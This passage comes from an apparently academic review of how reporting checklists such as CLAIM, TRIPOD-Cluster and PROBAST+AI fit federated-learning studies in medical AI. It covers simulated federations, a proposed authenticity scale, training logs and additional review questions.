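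Privacy noise is random variation that hospitals add to their model updates so that nobody can reconstruct patients' data from them. Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*, note that it tends to reduce performance and can widen performance gaps between groups of patients. If a team tests its model without noise and the hospitals later require it, the published AUC will probably be higher than that of the model they use. Yordanov and colleagues did not evaluate privacy noise, so their results do not show how much it would have reduced accuracy.

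Most of these gaps are arguably unimportant to a hospital choosing a finished model, because the model no longer changes once training ends. If another team tests it properly on new patients, the resulting AUC is trustworthy regardless of how the developers weighted their sites, even if the sites were simulated. PROBAST+AI separates the quality of development from the risk of bias in an evaluation, so an odd choice of weights need not count against a sound external validation.

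The argument does not help hospitals that want to train a new model together, because they need to know whether the method would work with their own networks, data and legal restrictions. This is a question of applicability, but PROBAST+AI covers applicability only for participants, predictors and outcome. A reviewer has no obvious place to record that the Dutch team simulated its federation, or that its recalibration required patients' outcomes to leave the hospital.

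### CLAIM and a federated X-ray study

CLAIM has similar gaps. Garcia-Dias and colleagues used FLIP to train a chest X-ray model with synthetic images at two sites, one in the United Kingdom and one in Thailand. Each site then scored the original and the newly trained model on images it had held back. The study was meant to show that the platform worked across borders, not that the model was accurate, so a low CLAIM total would be a poor measure of whether it succeeded. The study is still useful for seeing where CLAIM's items fit badly.

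| CLAIM 2024 item | Difficulty in a federation | What happened in the X-ray study |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Inclusion criteria | Sites may select patients differently | Both sites ran the same database query, which the team published |
| 9 Preprocessing | Nobody sees all the prepared images | The sites received the same software package |
| 25 Training details | Rounds and weights are settings too, but the item does not name them | The platform controlled the rounds and the averaging |
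| 33 Internal and external testing | A distant site can look like an external one | Both test sets came from sites that had helped to train the model |
| 39 Analysis of errors | Nobody can view all the misclassified images | No images left either site |

Under CLAIM's definitions, the tests in both countries were internal because the model was trained on other images at the same sites. An external test would require images from a third site.

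Item 39 is the hardest to satisfy because only model updates, patient counts, performance figures and logs left the sites. A radiologist in London could see that the model had done badly in Thailand but could not look at the images to find out why. Staff at each site would have to review the model's errors on their own patients, preferably using a shared form, and send back a summary.

The items on the reference standard (14 to 18) can also need separate answers for each site. Li and colleagues' review includes a study of heart CT scans at eight hospitals, some of which had no labels for their images, so one description of "the annotators" would not be enough. CLAIM has no item for site dropout, privacy noise or whether the sites were real or simulated.

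### Proposed remedies

#### A list of federated items

Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting checklist with eight groups of items, which covers most of the gaps described above. Authors would state whether the sites were real, how many patients and events each had, how they took part, and what information they exchanged. Authors would also report the aggregation method, the number of rounds, any privacy budget (a limit on how much the updates may reveal), site dropout, and performance at every site.

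The item on exchanged information would make the Dutch study's sharing of outcomes for recalibration easy to see. The list has no item on patients who appear at more than one hospital, although it calls for a clear separation between development and test data. The list's main weakness is that its five authors derived it from 22 cardiovascular studies without a Delphi survey or any test of whether other people can use it. It also repeats much of TRIPOD+AI, including intended use, missing data and calibration.

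#### TRIPOD-Cluster

Authors can already use TRIPOD-Cluster, by Debray and colleagues, to report differences between hospitals. Following this checklist would have exposed the invented hospitals' calibration errors and a variable that one site never recorded. It is the most useful existing remedy, but authors would have to describe the exchange of updates elsewhere.

#### A label for simulated federations

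A much smaller proposal comes from Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*. They want every abstract to include one sentence giving the study's level on a six-point scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | One institution, no federation |
| 1 | One dataset divided among artificial sites |
| 2 | Data from several real sites, pooled before the experiment |
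| 3 | Separate institutions that keep their own data |
| 4 | The same, with standardised data and partly automated training |
| 5 | Continuous, fully automated training within hospital systems |

The Dutch study is at Level 2. Its abstract names the registry but does not say that the federation was simulated, so readers have to infer this from details such as the desktop computer mentioned in the software section. Even Li and colleagues' table lists the study's sites as "16 hospitals+server", which suggests a working network.

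However, the level should not be used as a measure of quality. A Level 3 study can still leak test data or omit calibration. The Dutch study has better evidence on calibration than most of the real federations in Li and colleagues' review. Levels 4 and 5 mainly add standardisation and automation, which do not make an AUC more believable.

#### Automatic training records

Software could record some of this information without relying on authors to remember it. In the TrainTracks design, each hospital's system saves a version of its dataset whenever the data change. After every training run, a central database stores the version of the code, the settings, the aggregation method, and the version of the data at each hospital. A complete log could also show that a team had trained 30 versions of a model and published the best.

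TrainTracks is still a concept. Its designers judge that it would improve an existing platform on 15 of 47 applicable points in a reproducibility checklist, including 10 of the 12 on data. It would not improve the description of the research question or study design. Its version-tracking tool works with files, so hospitals that keep their records in databases would first have to export them.

FLIP is already in operation and records which sites have approved each project. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which a platform should permanently link each run to the sites' approvals, the software versions and the results. But a platform can meet this standard while restricting who may see the record. Unless a journal required access for peer reviewers, the record would help only the team that kept it.

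Logs cannot replace judgement either, because a system can record that a hospital used version 12 of its dataset without detecting that the creatinine values are in the wrong units.

#### A dedicated guideline

Elwes and colleagues write that extensive checklists for reproducible medical research with federated learning are missing. The EQUATOR Network, which keeps a register of health research reporting guidelines, does not appear to list one in development. Its page *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* lists seven projects under artificial intelligence and modelling, on subjects such as mental health and endoscopy, but none on federated learning, though a project could be listed elsewhere in the register. The register's entry for the TRIPOD+AI statement by Collins and colleagues was last updated in January 2025. It includes specialised versions for clustered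 data, systematic reviews and language models, but not for federated learning.

A full guideline would take years to develop, add to a crowded field, and largely repeat existing items on predictors, outcomes and missing data. The TRIPOD-Cluster group met in person 11 times over four years. A short supplement to TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM would be better. It could take the federation-specific items from Li and colleagues' list, add one on shared patients, and refer authors to TRIPOD-Cluster for results by site. A Delphi panel could review 10 or 15 items much faster than a complete checklist.

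### Adding questions to PROBAST+AI

Moons and colleagues have a ready answer to complaints about missing questions. They describe the existing ones as "the minimal and most essential items" and write that users can always assess other aspects of a study. A reviewer of federated models is therefore free to add questions without waiting for a new version of the tool. The gaps in the Dutch example suggest these:

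| Domain | Additional question | Answer for the Dutch study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Did the team check for patients who appear at more than one site? | No information |
| Predictors | Did the team compare the distribution of each predictor between sites? | No information |
| Analysis, development | Did each site have enough data for the steps it carried out alone? | Probably no |
| Analysis, development | Could the sites repeat the training without sharing patient-level data? | No |
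| Analysis, evaluation | Did the team assess calibration at each site? | Yes |

This reply works well for a single review if the reviewers know which difficulties federation creates, but a general reviewer may not think to add questions about recalibration or shared patients. If every team adds its own questions, their ratings will also be even harder to compare than they are now.

Reviewers can reduce the second problem by answering the standard questions first and publishing that rating separately. They can then list the added questions with their answers and state whether any answer changed the rating. For the Dutch study, the standard rating of the evaluation would remain low risk. The "no" answer on repeating the training without shared data would appear beside it as a warning to hospitals planning their own federation.
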